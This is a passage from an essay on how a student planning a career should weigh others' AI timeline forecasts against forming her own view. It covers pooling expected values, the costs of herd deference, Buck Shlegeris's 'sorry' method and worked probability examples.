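People who work to reduce AI risk have a further reason to consider more than the probabilities. One reader of *Broad Timelines* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought most people should focus on early arrival even if it is not the most likely case. The reader argued that fewer people are working on that case, that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so good work could achieve more. Ord agrees that governments should prepare more for an early date, but he suspects that AI risk specialists may already be betting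 on one.

When the consequences also depend on which source is right, pooling the probability by itself gives the wrong answer. A comment under the post *Ingroup deference* describes a plan whose inventor sees a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts see a 10% chance of earning $100. The plan is worth $900 if the inventor is right and $10 if the experts are, so for someone who trusts both equally, its expected value is $455. Averaging the chances to 50% and the payoffs to $550, then multiplying, would give only $275.

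The same thing can happen with AI timelines, because people who expect AGI soon often also expect it to have larger effects. If group A thinks AGI would make a medical degree worthless and group B thinks it would barely change hospitals, the student should estimate the degree's value under each group's view and average the two.

### When to form one's own view

So far the student has used only other people's forecasts. She could defer further by adopting one person's forecast instead of pooling several. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines?*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, half-seriously considers assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. The forecasters were all cleverer than the writer and had spent thousands more hours on the question, so there seemed to be no good way to choose between them.

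Rolling the die is worse than averaging because it throws away most of the information. With A, B and C, the student would go to medical school two times out of three, even though the pooled forecast weighs against it. But the author is right that nobody can defer neutrally. Following superforecasters means deciding that track records matter most, while following laboratory leaders means favouring inside information. The student needs some understanding of the subject to make that choice well.

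The author eventually rejected blind deference, partly because someone who defers blindly can't update when something new happens, and partly because deferring this way spoils surveys and prediction markets for everybody else. The author doesn't recommend forming a completely independent view either. That would mean ignoring every existing forecast, studying machine learning from scratch and building a model of computing power, and the author doubts that anybody is proposing this.

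When members of a community defer to an expert, each member's answers can improve while a survey of the whole community becomes less accurate. Suppose a well-known forecaster answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and each of eleven forum members manages 70% alone. Any one member does better by copying the forecaster. But if all eleven copy, the forum is right only 80% of the time, while a majority vote of eleven independent answers would be right 92% of the time.

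A member therefore helps the others by working out her own answer, even though it is probably worse than the forecaster's. She can publish it, wait for the others to publish theirs, and then act on the majority's answer instead of her own.

The 92% figure holds only if the members' errors are unrelated, which is too optimistic an assumption for people who read the same few forecasters. The gain from eleven people thinking for themselves could be quite small if they all start from the same chart of task lengths. It would be larger if some of them looked at evidence the others had ignored.

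Copying can also lead to more copying. *Dangers of deference* warns that this gets worse when people choose whom to follow by how many followers that person already has. The opinions then become less useful for planning, because hardly anyone is checking them against the world, and investing money based on them can attract hype and fraud.

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (posting as Buck, 2020) proposes a compromise between copying others' views and building a full model. He borrows an idea from software that checks mathematical proofs. In one such program, a mathematician can type "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved, and the program accepts it for now and checks the rest. Shlegeris thinks people should know which steps in their own arguments are "sorrys".

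The student could do this in an evening. She might write that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep growing at the current rate, that an AI able to do month-long tasks could do most office jobs, and that companies will be able to pay for the computing power. She could check the first claim herself and note that she is relying on Kokotajlo for the other two. Her forecast wouldn't change, but she would know which news should change it and be less likely to mistake his reasons for her own.

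*Tools for deferring gracefully* lists some signs that a person is deferring without noticing, such as when an idea immediately brings a particular person to mind or a claim feels like something everyone knows. Neither sign proves that she is deferring, but both are reasons to look for a missing "sorry".

Buck worries that people who only defer never practise thinking for themselves, a skill a community needs if it is to produce anyone worth deferring to. They may not even learn which arguments the experts find convincing. But he doesn't want everybody to build a model of everything. He thinks someone who runs an organisation's office should be able to do so without feeling inferior to colleagues who work full-time on understanding AI.

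In a reply to Buck, Richard Ngo points out that when a community is systematically wrong about a subject, longstanding members will tend to have worse opinions on it than newcomers, and they won't notice because everyone around them shares the mistake. A forum member who forms her own view entirely from forum posts may therefore end up with the forum's view.

Building models also takes a lot of time. If 10,000 forum readers each spent 100 hours on one, they would use about 500 years of full-time work, and many of the models would be small variations on the same few trends. More study doesn't reliably produce agreement either, since Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil still give very different dates. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that the subject gets far too much attention, that it frightens newcomers without helping them act, and that some people would have been better off knowing roughly 90%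 less of the debate.

Building one's own model of AI timelines seems most worthwhile for people whose forecasts influence many others, such as researchers, grant-makers and officials who advise governments. It is also a good way for someone who wants to work on AI to learn. Such a beginner can assume that her teachers are right while constantly asking them why, and stop deferring as her understanding improves.

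The student has less to gain from forming her own view. Suppose she studies AI for months and concludes that the chance of AGI by 2036 is only 5%. If she gives her own view 10% of the weight and the pooled forecast of 28.3% the other 90%, her new forecast is 26%, still above the 20% at which her decision would change. To get below 20%, she would have to give her own view more than a third of the weight, which is a lot for a beginner. She would do better to spend a few days finding out how A, B and C reached their numbers, because changing the weights between them can move her forecast from 41% to 22%.
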